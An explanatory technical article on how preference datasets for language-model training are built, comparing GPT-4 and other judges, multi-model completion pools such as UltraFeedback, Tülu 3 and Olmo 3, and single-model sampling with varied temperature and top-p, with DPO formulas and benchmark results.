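# GPT-4 as a judge for preference data: completions from several models or from one model with varied settings

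## How AI judgements become preference training data

Preference data is training material for language models. Each item contains a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. Developers use it late in training, after a model has learned from example answers, to make the model's output more helpful, more accurate or less harmful. At first, paid human annotators supplied the labels. Since 2023, GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, and other models of similar strength have supplied many of them.

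The answers GPT-4 judges also come from language models. Several models can each answer a prompt, or one model can answer it several times with different instructions or randomness settings. This choice affects how much the two answers being compared differ in quality and how closely they resemble what the model being trained would write. If GPT-4 is one of the models used, some of the answers it judges are its own.

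### Generator, judge and trained model

Take the prompt "How long do I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?" Four models answer it. An answer that a language model writes to a prompt is a *completion*, and a model that writes completions for the dataset is a *generator*. A further model, the *judge*, reads the completions and scores each one from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and the developer averages the scores. (The ones below are fictitious.)

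| Generator | Completion, in brief | Mean score | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six to seven minutes in boiling water, then into cold water | 4.75 | chosen |
| B | About six minutes | 4.00 | dropped |
| C | Ten to twelve minutes | 2.00 | rejected |
| D | A paragraph on the nutrients in eggs, with no time given | 1.50 | dropped |

The completion with the highest score, here A's, becomes the *chosen* one. The *rejected* one is picked at random from the other three, here C's. Only these two completions and the prompt go into the dataset, as a *preference pair*. The *trained model* learns from the pair to make answers like A's more likely and answers like C's less likely.

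Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each of about 64,000 prompts and had GPT-4 score the answers. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used those scores to build preference pairs for training a small chat model. They paired the top-scoring completion for each prompt with a random one of the other three, instead of always the worst, to get more variety and a harder training task.

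The judge can also be one of the models that generate the completions, as GPT-4 was in UltraFeedback. This can bias the scores, because judges tend to score their own completions too generously (*self-preference*).

Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that a "chosen" completion is only better than the alternatives on offer, and that all of them may be wrong. Judges seldom decline to pick a winner in such cases. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared a GPT-4.1 judge with human votes and found that the judge declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, even though ties included cases where both answers were poor.

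### What the pairs train

Developers use preference pairs in two main ways. The older one is to train a *reward model*, a model that gives any completion a score. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which assumes that each completion *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of one completion beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

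$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Here *r_1* and *r_2* are the hidden scores of the two completions, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

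To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(*r(x, y_w)* − *r(x, y_l)*) over the dataset, where *y_w* is the chosen completion and *y_l* the rejected one. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes new completions, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the scores up, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The pairs affect this model only through the reward model, so it doesn't have to imitate them, but the reward model has to score text that may be quite unlike the text it learned from.

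Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The reinforcement learning problem just described has a known best solution, in which the model's original probability for each completion grows or shrinks according to its reward. They turned that relation around and wrote the reward in terms of the model's probabilities. One awkward term remains, but it depends only on the prompt, and since Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, it cancels. That leaves the loss function of DPO, short for direct preference optimization:

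$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In words:

- π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained model gives to a completion, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage of training.
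- The ratio ρ(*y_w*) measures how much likelier the chosen completion has become since the start, and ρ(*y_l*) does the same for the rejected one.
- β sets how tightly the model stays tied to its starting point. With a large β, a small shift in probabilities is already enough to satisfy the loss.
- σ converts the difference into a probability that the label is right, and the negative logarithm makes the penalty large when that probability is low.
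- 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs.

At the first step both ratios equal 1, so every pair has the same loss, log 2. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen completion and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

The DPO formula does not include the judge's scores, so it treats a pair scored 4.75 against 2.00 the same way as a pair scored 4.75 against 4.50. The *quality gap*, meaning how much better the chosen completion is than the rejected one, therefore depends on which completions the developer pairs. DPO also does not generate new text from the model being trained, so the model learns only from completions already in the dataset, whoever wrote them.

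### From human annotators to GPT-4

*AI feedback* means scores, comparisons or critiques from a model instead of a human annotator. Its use at scale goes back to December 2022, when *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic had trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. The assistant wrote two completions to a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour. A separate model then answered a multiple-choice question about which completion was less harmful, according to a principle drawn from a list of 16. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which Anthropic mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The motive was partly cost, and partly that a developer who changes the objective can rewrite a principle instead of commissioning new labels.

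Researchers were using GPT-4 as an annotator within months of its release in March 2023. In May, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 66% of the time. The paper's simulated annotators, a mixture of models and prompts, labelled 1,000 outputs for $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human annotation. In June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% between humans.

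The 65% and 85% agreement figures are not directly comparable, because the prompts, the treatment of ties and the source of the completions all differed. The higher figure is therefore not evidence of progress. AlpacaFarm's pairs came from one model answering twice, while the MT-Bench pairs came from different models. Agreement on the MT-Bench pairs rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in ability between the two models widened. A judge looks more reliable when the completions differ more in quality, which is one reason their source matters.

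Even if AI labels often agree with human labels, they may not train a model equally well. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using Google's PaLM 2 rather than GPT-4 as the judge. They took existing sets of completion pairs and changed only who labelled them. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to a baseline trained on neither set of labels 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%.

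A month later, Tunstall and colleagues introduced Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by DPO on UltraFeedback with no human annotation. It scored 7.34 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times its size and trained on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-4 grades MT-Bench and had also scored Zephyr's training data, so some of the lead may come from Zephyr having learned GPT-4's preferences.

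The price argument for AI labels has grown stronger. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy but with little bias, and AI labels as consistent but quite biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that every label shares, which may be part of why the leading laboratories still pay for human data and guard it closely.

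### Which GPT-4, and what has replaced it

"GPT-4" can refer to several models. The original came out in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo that November, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025. UltraFeedback used GPT-4, while *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's openly documented training recipe, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and four days later Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that they had been shut down. Two later versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still accept requests in early December 2026, but OpenAI will shut them down on 14 January 2027 and recommends gpt-6-luna as a replacement. Without a special arrangement with OpenAI, nobody can now rerun UltraFeedback's scoring with the version of GPT-4 that produced it.

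This matters less for new datasets. *Tulu 3* had five judges label the same completions to 10,000 prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The models' average benchmark scores were 57.3 with GPT-4o as judge, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo and 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download and keep. The lowest average was 56.6, with the smaller Llama 3.1 70B. Switching judges therefore changed the average scores little, though these averages don't measure how often the judges agreed on individual pairs.

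Newer general-purpose models now do most of this work, alongside ready-made reward models. Reinforcement learning also uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt that a model checks one by one. Some recipes use no judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the GPT-4o bill for Tülu 3 at about $10,000. Its own recipe has one small model write every chosen completion and an even smaller one write every rejected completion, so the model that wrote a completion determines its label.

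### How many generators, and is the trained model one of them?

Whether completions come from one model or several is a separate question from whether they come from the model being trained or from other models. Each combination exists, though discussions of preference data often treat the two questions as the same.

| | The trained model writes completions | The trained model writes none |
|---|---|---|
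| **One generator** | Constitutional AI: the assistant writes both completions, then trains on the harmlessness comparisons (Bai and colleagues) | Constraint pairs: one strong model answers with and without a constraint, and a different model trains on the result (Lambert) |
| **Several generators** | Tülu 3: a pool of outside models plus the model about to be trained (*Tulu 3*) | Zephyr: UltraFeedback's pool of 17, for a model built on Mistral 7B, which was not in the pool (Tunstall and colleagues) |

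Constraint pairs, the least familiar of these, don't need a judge to compare the completions. In Lambert's example, GPT-4.5 writes one poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g, and another without that condition. The dataset stores the version of the prompt that includes the condition, so the first poem is the chosen completion and the second is the rejected one.

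*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compares pairs from UltraFeedback's pool with pairs that the trained model wrote itself, using the same reward model to label both. This comparison moves along the grid's diagonal because both the number of generators and their identity change, so either could explain a difference in results. *Tulu 3* makes a comparison within the bottom row, using several generators throughout, with and without the trained model among them.

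A completion is *on-policy* if the model being trained, or a recent version of it, generated it, and *off-policy* if any other model did. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where the model that acts is called the "policy". A pair is *fully on-policy* if both completions are on-policy, and *half on-policy* if only one is.

Papers use the term "on-policy" loosely. *Tulu 3* describes data as "strictly on-policy" when one completion comes from the model being trained and the other from elsewhere, so the data is only half on-policy. Lambert notes that work on preferences often applies the term to anything from the same model family. The original DPO procedure is fully on-policy because the reference model generates both completions. When the dataset comes from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen completions to reduce the mismatch.

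Even fully on-policy data goes out of date, because the model changes as it learns. Bai and colleagues expected their pairs to resemble the assistant's own output "at least during early phases" of reinforcement learning. As a remedy, Lee and colleagues describe periodically retraining the reward model on fresh completions, which takes time and requires new labels.

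## Taking completions from several models

UltraFeedback drew completions from a pool of models, and two later open recipes, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, adapted this approach with newer models. Tülu 3's updated pipeline improved on older datasets. Olmo 3's first attempt, which also used a stronger judge, brought no improvement. Its developers saw gains only after they made sure that weak models answered every prompt.

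### How UltraFeedback collected its completions

Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback from 63,967 prompts in six public datasets. They took 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, whose prompts are largely machine-written. Most of the rest came from FLAN, a large set of conventional language tasks. The others came from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises. TruthfulQA is also a benchmark, so training a model on UltraFeedback exposes it to the benchmark's questions. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues left those questions out when they reused the prompts for *Tülu 3* (2024).

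The pool had 17 models in three groups. (The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters.)

- **Commercial models:** GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard.
- **Models built on Meta's Llama:** UltraLM 13B and 65B, WizardLM 7B, 13B and 70B, Vicuna 33B, Llama 2 Chat 7B, 13B and 70B, and Alpaca 7B.
- **Other open models:** MPT-30B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, StarChat and Pythia-12B.

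For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four different models at random, which gave 255,864 completions. With a random draw, GPT-4 answers just under a quarter of the prompts, and about 42% of prompts get no answer from any commercial model. So for many prompts, the best available completion comes from an open model released in 2023.

Each completion also had its own *principle*, an instruction in the system prompt, which a model reads before the user's prompt. Cui and colleagues wrote one principle by hand for each kind of behaviour they wanted, and GPT-4 wrote ten more based on each. Under the honesty principle, the model should hedge with phrases such as "I guess" and "perhaps" when it is unsure. Under another, it should end with a confidence figure, such as 80%. Cui and colleagues drew the principle for each completion at random from a set that depended on the prompt's source. Two models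 could therefore answer the same question under different instructions, so a difference in their scores may come from the principle as well as from the model.

### Does mixing model sizes stop style from tracking quality?

If one series of models wrote most of the good completions, its mannerisms would predict the label. Llama 2 Chat, for instance, opened one UltraFeedback completion with "Hello! I'm happy to help you with your question." A trained model could learn a surface feature like this greeting, a *style shortcut*, instead of whatever made the answer good.

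Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this by including models of several sizes from the same series. The 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat write in much the same style, but the smaller one makes more mistakes, so that style should appear in both chosen and rejected completions.

This works for only part of the pool. Only UltraLM, WizardLM and Llama 2 Chat appear in more than one size, and they account for 8 of the 17 models. A random draw includes two sizes of the same series for about 28% of prompts. The method doesn't depend entirely on such pairs, since a series can also win on one prompt and lose on another. But the GPT models scored best on all four aspects that GPT-4 judged, and the pool has no weak GPT model to write bad answers in the same style.

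Mixing models of different sizes also can't help when the judge rewards style. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and human annotators both favour longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. A long answer then gets a better label for its length, whichever model wrote it.

One UltraFeedback prompt, about the best time of day to take vitamin D, shows the design partly working. For following the instruction, GPT-4 gave 3 out of 5 to Falcon's two sentences, 4 to its own two short paragraphs, and 5 each to longer answers from Llama 2 Chat 70B and UltraLM 13B. A 13B model beat GPT-4, so knowing which model wrote each answer wouldn't have been enough to predict the winner. Length would have predicted the scores quite well, because the two longest answers got the highest scores and the shortest got the lowest.

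Cui and colleagues offer only one example as evidence that a reward model trained on their data avoids the length shortcut. Their reward model gave 0.42 to a correct explanation of the @ symbol in Python and −0.10 to a longer one that was partly wrong, which shows only that it doesn't always score longer answers higher. A proper test would compare UltraFeedback with a version with one model size per series, but Cui and colleagues report no such comparison. On the available evidence, mixing sizes weakens the link between a series' manner and the label, and does little about length or formatting.

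### Tülu 3's newer pool

Tülu 3 kept UltraFeedback's procedure of picking four models at random to answer each prompt, but changed the pool of models. Lambert and colleagues moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, added some of the best models then available, and replaced those they could no longer get, such as WizardLM. Their 22 outside models include Qwen2.5 in four sizes, from 7B to 72B, and InternLM2.5 in three. GPT-4o is the only commercial one. The pool also mixes sizes much more than UltraFeedback's did, with 17 of the 22 models appearing alongside another size from the same family, compared with 8 of 17 in UltraFeedback.

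They also added completions from the model they were about to train. For prompts already used in supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns from example answers, they produced 96,911 off-policy pairs, with both completions from other models, and 19,444 half on-policy pairs, with one completion from the model itself. The half on-policy pairs were about a sixth of the total for these prompts. Including on-policy completions raised the average benchmark score compared with using only other models' completions.

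To see whether the newer pipeline could improve old preference datasets, Lambert and colleagues took the prompts from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref and replaced the original completions and labels with newly generated and judged ones. Models trained by DPO on the regenerated data did better than models trained on the originals. This is good evidence for the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the pool contributed, because the completions and their labels changed together.

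Making more pairs from a dataset's existing completions is a cheaper way to expand it. Four completions can form up to six pairs, so Lambert and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 without adding a prompt. The largest version performed about as well as the smallest, and slightly worse on a few benchmarks. Adding new prompts produced clear gains on several measures. A limited generation budget is therefore better spent on new prompts than on more pairs for old ones.

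### Olmo 3 and the loss of contrast

Stronger models don't automatically produce better preference data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge and assembled a new pool, again of 22 models. The pool included GPT-4.1, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and many versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. To compare the resulting data with the preference data for OLMo 2, the previous model in the series, they trained a 7B development model on each. The last column below leaves out AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers.

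| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| New judge and new pool | 55.4 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| The same, with weak models for every prompt | 56.3 | 44.4 | 57.8 |
| The same, with the worst completion as rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Fixed model pair only | 57.6 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
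| Fixed model pair plus repaired judged pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 | 61.7 |

The new judge and pool made no difference to the overall average. Scores rose by 12 points on AlpacaEval 2 but fell by 1.7 points on the other eight benchmarks taken together. As with Zephyr on MT-Bench, the AlpacaEval gain needs some caution, because Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to label the pairs and to grade the benchmark.

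Their explanation is that most of the generators had become too good. When four capable models answer a prompt, the best and second-best completions may hardly differ, so a model trained on the pair learns little from it. They made two changes to widen the quality gap.

First, they picked out seven models that were small or from an earlier generation: OLMo 2 1B and 7B, Yi 9B and 34B, Phi-4 Mini, and Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B. Exactly two of the four completions for each prompt now had to come from these weak models. They estimate that the earlier random draw had picked two or more weak models for only about a third of prompts. With seven weak models in 22, it would have picked none for about 19% of prompts.

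Second, they used the lowest-scoring completion as the rejected one. Tülu 3 had picked the rejected completion at random from those that scored below the best, which could pair two good answers.

The first change added 0.9 points to the overall average and the second added 1.1. Both results fit the explanation, although Ettinger and colleagues give no error margins for these averages. Most of the improvement over the OLMo 2 data still comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other eight benchmarks, the repaired data leads by only 0.7 points, so the repair mainly recovered what the new pool had lost. Using a stronger model as the judge did not help, since GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 in early experiments.

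### Combining judged pairs with a fixed model pair

The largest gain came from adding pairs that no judge had labelled. Ettinger and colleagues used a *fixed model pair*, a method from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen completion and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The hypothesis is that the difference between two completions matters more than how good either one is.

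Used alone, the fixed pair scored 57.6, about the same as the repaired judged pairs at 57.4. It was 6.5 points ahead on MATH, a set of competition problems, but 3.7 points behind on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Together, the two scored 60.4. More than two thirds of the gain over the fixed pair alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The case for combining them would be stronger if the gain were spread more evenly across benchmarks.

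Both kinds of pair were biased toward longer completions. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen completion was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one (a token is a word or part of one). For the fixed pair, the figure was 564. Large models tend to write more than small ones, and GPT judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the chosen completion tended to be the longer one even though most model series in the pool came in several sizes. This is the clearest evidence that mixing model sizes doesn't remove the length bias.

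Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat and multi-turn parts of the data, keeping only pairs whose completions differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model gave much shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics benchmarks, but their own testers almost always preferred it. After the final stage of reinforcement learning, it also outperformed the version trained without the filter. They suspect this is because reinforcement learning capped the 7B model's answers at about 8,000 tokens, so a model that wasted fewer tokens could fit in more reasoning.

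### Choosing the models

| | UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models in the pool | 17 | 22 | 22 |
| Models with a sibling of another size | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| Commercial models | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Completions per prompt | Four, at random | Four, at random, some prompts also with the trained model | Four, exactly two from weak models |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |

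None of these projects varied only the number of models in the pool, so there is no good evidence for any particular number. With four completions per prompt, a larger pool adds variety across the dataset but doesn't give the judge more completions to compare for any one prompt. It also means running more models. *Thomson* (2026), a recent recipe for continuing the training of existing models, has every model in the pool answer every prompt. This gives the judge more to compare, but each added model means another completion to generate and judge for every prompt.

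*Spread of ability.* The Olmo 3 result suggests planning the spread of ability, but an earlier experiment seems to conflict with that. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sorted UltraFeedback's generators into top, middle and bottom groups by average score and trained on completions from one group at a time. It concluded that GPT-4's choice between completions mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them. Both findings can hold. A group of strong models from 2023 may still have made enough mistakes for GPT-4 to find a clear winner, while strong models from 2025 gave GPT-4.1 fewer clear differences to judge. If so, the average strength of a pool matters less than whether the judge can usually find one completion that is clearly worse.

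Size is a poor guide to that spread when a pool includes several model families. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), which built a dataset from nine models without a judge, notes that Gemma 2 2B outperforms Qwen1.5 4B despite having half the parameters. A dataset builder therefore needs benchmark scores, or the judge's average scores on a trial batch, to decide which models are weak.

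Recent recipes differ in how wide they make the quality gap between the chosen and rejected completions. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same rule as Olmo 3, choosing the highest-scoring completion and rejecting the lowest, but its candidates come from the models in training instead of an outside pool. *Thomson* rejects the second-best completion in the pool, or the trained model's own if that ranked third or lower. A close second may teach finer distinctions, but Ettinger and colleagues would expect it to provide too little contrast. The two recipes are for different models and purposes, so their results can't show which gap is better.

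Including several sizes of model from each family provides completions that share a style but vary in quality, as Cui and colleagues intended. To avoid self-preference, *Thomson* excludes every model from the judge's family. Olmo 3, however, used GPT-4.1 as both a generator and the judge.

A pool of models is practical only if enough suitable models exist. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, so Ettinger and colleagues wanted the completions in its dataset to include such reasoning. Because too few open models provided it, they used a fixed pair of Qwen3 models.

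*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) lists UltraFeedback under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse. A dataset's licence doesn't determine whether the providers of GPT-4, Bard and the other generators allow developers to train on their models' output, so a builder has to check each model's terms. *Thomson* simplifies this by using only permissively licensed models with open weights. Prompts can raise the same problem. When Ettinger and colleagues filtered data for an earlier training stage, they removed ShareGPT prompts from one collection because of doubts about the prompts' origin. ShareGPT supplied almost a third of UltraFeedback's prompts.

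### How fast a pool ages

The models being trained can become stronger than those in a pool within about a year. In late 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that their best data gave a higher average score than UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points for an 8B model and 3.3 points for a 70B model. They suggest that UltraFeedback worked less well for the larger model because most of its completions came from models weaker than the one being trained. This is plausible but not firmly established, because their mix also had several times as many pairs, and the 70B version included about 83,000 pairs from real user prompts that the 8B version lacked.

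Completions that no longer help a model when it imitates them can still be useful in preference pairs. While developing Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model directly on the chosen completions from Qwen3 32B, and its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same completions with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B and trained with DPO, the score rose to 72.9. They conjecture that the model had already learned from better examples, so imitating these made it worse, but it could still learn from the contrast with bad answers.

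A builder who updates a pool should therefore keep some old models when adding new ones. New models at the top keep the chosen completions from falling too far behind the model being trained, and old or small models at the bottom supply the rejected completions. Yi 34B, for example, was an ordinary member of Tülu 3's pool in 2024 and one of Olmo 3's seven weak models a year later.

The prompts stay in use longer than the completions. Olmo 3's final preference data for its chat model still includes 22,303 UltraFeedback prompts, all with new completions.

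## Taking completions from one model with varied settings

A developer who doesn't want to run 17 or 22 models can give one model the same prompt several times. A language model's output is partly random, so the answers differ, and the *sampling settings* control how much: temperature, top-p, random seed and system prompt. This is simpler, but one model's answers tend to be closer in quality than answers from several models. Developers usually compensate by generating more completions than they keep.

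### What each setting changes

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every candidate token *i* a score, the logit *z_i*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The *temperature* *T* divides the logits first:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is answering the soft-boiled egg prompt and has written "Boil the egg for". Only three tokens can follow: "six" with a logit of 2, "seven" with 1 and "ten" with 0.

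| Temperature | "six" | "seven" | "ten" | Chance of at least one "ten" in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 56.3% | 28.9% | 14.8% | 47% |

Temperature changes how often the less likely tokens appear, but not how the tokens rank by probability. Near zero, the model always picks the most likely token (*greedy decoding*), so every completion is the same. At a temperature of 0.5, this model would seldom write "ten", so there would be few bad answers to reject.

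*Top-p* removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and rescales them to total 100%. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "six" and "seven" add up to 91%, so "ten" drops out. At a temperature of 1.5 they reach only 85%, so "ten" stays in. A real vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens, and top-p mostly removes ones that make no sense in context. But a low value can also remove the plausible mistakes that make good rejected completions. *Top-k* is a cruder version that keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

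The *seed* is the starting number for the random number generator. Changing it gives another draw from the same probabilities, and reusing it lets a developer reproduce a completion.

The *system prompt* changes the logits themselves, because the model reads it before the question, so it can move the model to a different approach, such as explaining how yolk sets instead of listing steps. UltraFeedback's principles did this across a whole pool. *SIMPLEMIX* tried a related instruction, asking for another answer that differs from all the previous ones in tone, strategy, structure or some other respect.

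*Just Say What You Want* (2024) also uses the prompt to set the label. It prompts the model once for a top-notch answer worth 10 out of 10 and once for an answer worth some lower score. The first answer becomes the chosen completion and the second the rejected one. This saves the cost of a judge, but the label reflects only the requested score, so if the two answers are equally good, one is still labeled as rejected.

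### What a higher temperature costs

Raising the temperature to about 1 reduces quality only slightly. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 81.6% of them at temperature 0, 79.2% at 0.6 and 78.3% at 1.0.

They also trained a small add-on that picks a temperature for each prompt. It learned to pick low temperatures for mathematics and high ones for stories. On UltraFeedback's prompts it beat every fixed temperature from 0 to 1, but won only 51% to 55% of comparisons, so the quality of completions can't have differed much between the fixed temperatures there.

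High temperatures mainly harm tokens that have to be exactly right. In another test, Dhuliawala and colleagues asked for a story in which every sentence starts with "Ab". High fixed temperatures did badly because the model didn't follow the rule. An add-on that could change the temperature at every token set it to an average of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest.

They found that the text can start to degrade at temperatures above 1.0. *SIMPLEMIX* sampled Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at temperatures of 0.7, 2 and 3, and the scores from its reward model fell as the temperature rose. Long answers are especially fragile because each token builds on the ones before it. If every token has a 0.1% chance of permanently derailing the text, a 500-token completion has a 39% chance of being derailed. If the chance per token is 1%, almost every completion of that length is derailed.

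Incoherent text is easy to reject, but a model learns very little from it. The model hardly ever writes such text at normal settings, so users wouldn't notice if it became even rarer. DPO also gives less weight to a pair once the model ranks it correctly, and the model probably needs only a few updates to tell fluent text from gibberish. Even when the text is coherent, temperature can affect its style, which becomes a problem if most rejected completions come from the higher temperature.

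### Drawing several completions and keeping two

The usual procedure is to draw *n* completions from one model, score them all, and keep the best as the chosen completion and a poor one as the rejected completion. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used a version of this procedure that later papers copied. Their paper is mainly about a new training method, but they also wanted data closer to what their models would write than UltraFeedback's stored completions.

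Meng and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts and discarded its completions. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct each answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 0.8. PairRM, a small model trained to compare answers, scored the five. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen completion and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, and each model then trained on its own pairs. Results improved significantly when they replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. A good judge may matter more here than with completions from several models, because answers from one model are harder to tell apart.

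Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a method between sampling from one model and sampling from a pool of models. Human annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, which came from two variants of the model, with varied temperatures to make the responses as diverse as possible. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons of responses from the latest version to keep its reward model accurate.

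*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used rejection sampling, which means repeatedly sampling answers and keeping the good ones, while training its models to work with images. Meta then reused the discarded answers as rejected completions in extra preference pairs.

Later research has mostly varied the number of completions drawn per prompt. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, drew two, with temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 and top-k 50. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, kept SimPO's prompts and temperature but drew up to 400 completions per prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, also had a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers from the model being trained, to compare these pairs with pairs from several models.

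| Recipe | Generator | Completions per prompt | Temperature | Who or what chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Two variants of the model | 2 | Varied | Human annotators |
| Meng and colleagues | The model about to be trained | 5 | 0.8 | PairRM or ArmoRM |
| Sun and colleagues | The model about to be trained | 2 | 0.7 | PairRM |
| Xiao and colleagues | The model about to be trained | 2 to 400 | 0.8 | Mainly ArmoRM |

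None of these recipes uses GPT-4 as the judge. Five completions for each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts make 320,000 to score, and 400 for each would make more than 25 million. A small reward model on the developer's own hardware can score that many far more cheaply than GPT-4.

A recipe from October 2026 combines the two approaches. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) collects five completions per prompt from four models:

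| Generator | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B again | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The recipe includes a second set of answers from the 7B model to add variety. It uses a smaller model, rather than a higher temperature, to get a reliably weaker answer.

### Which completion to reject

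Xiao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how many completions to draw and which one to reject. They measured results by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained model's answers with reference answers, and a correction removes the advantage of writing more. Going from two draws to five helped all four of their models, though one of them only slightly:

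| Model | Before DPO | Best and worst of 2 | Best and worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, lightly fine-tuned | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, lightly fine-tuned | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
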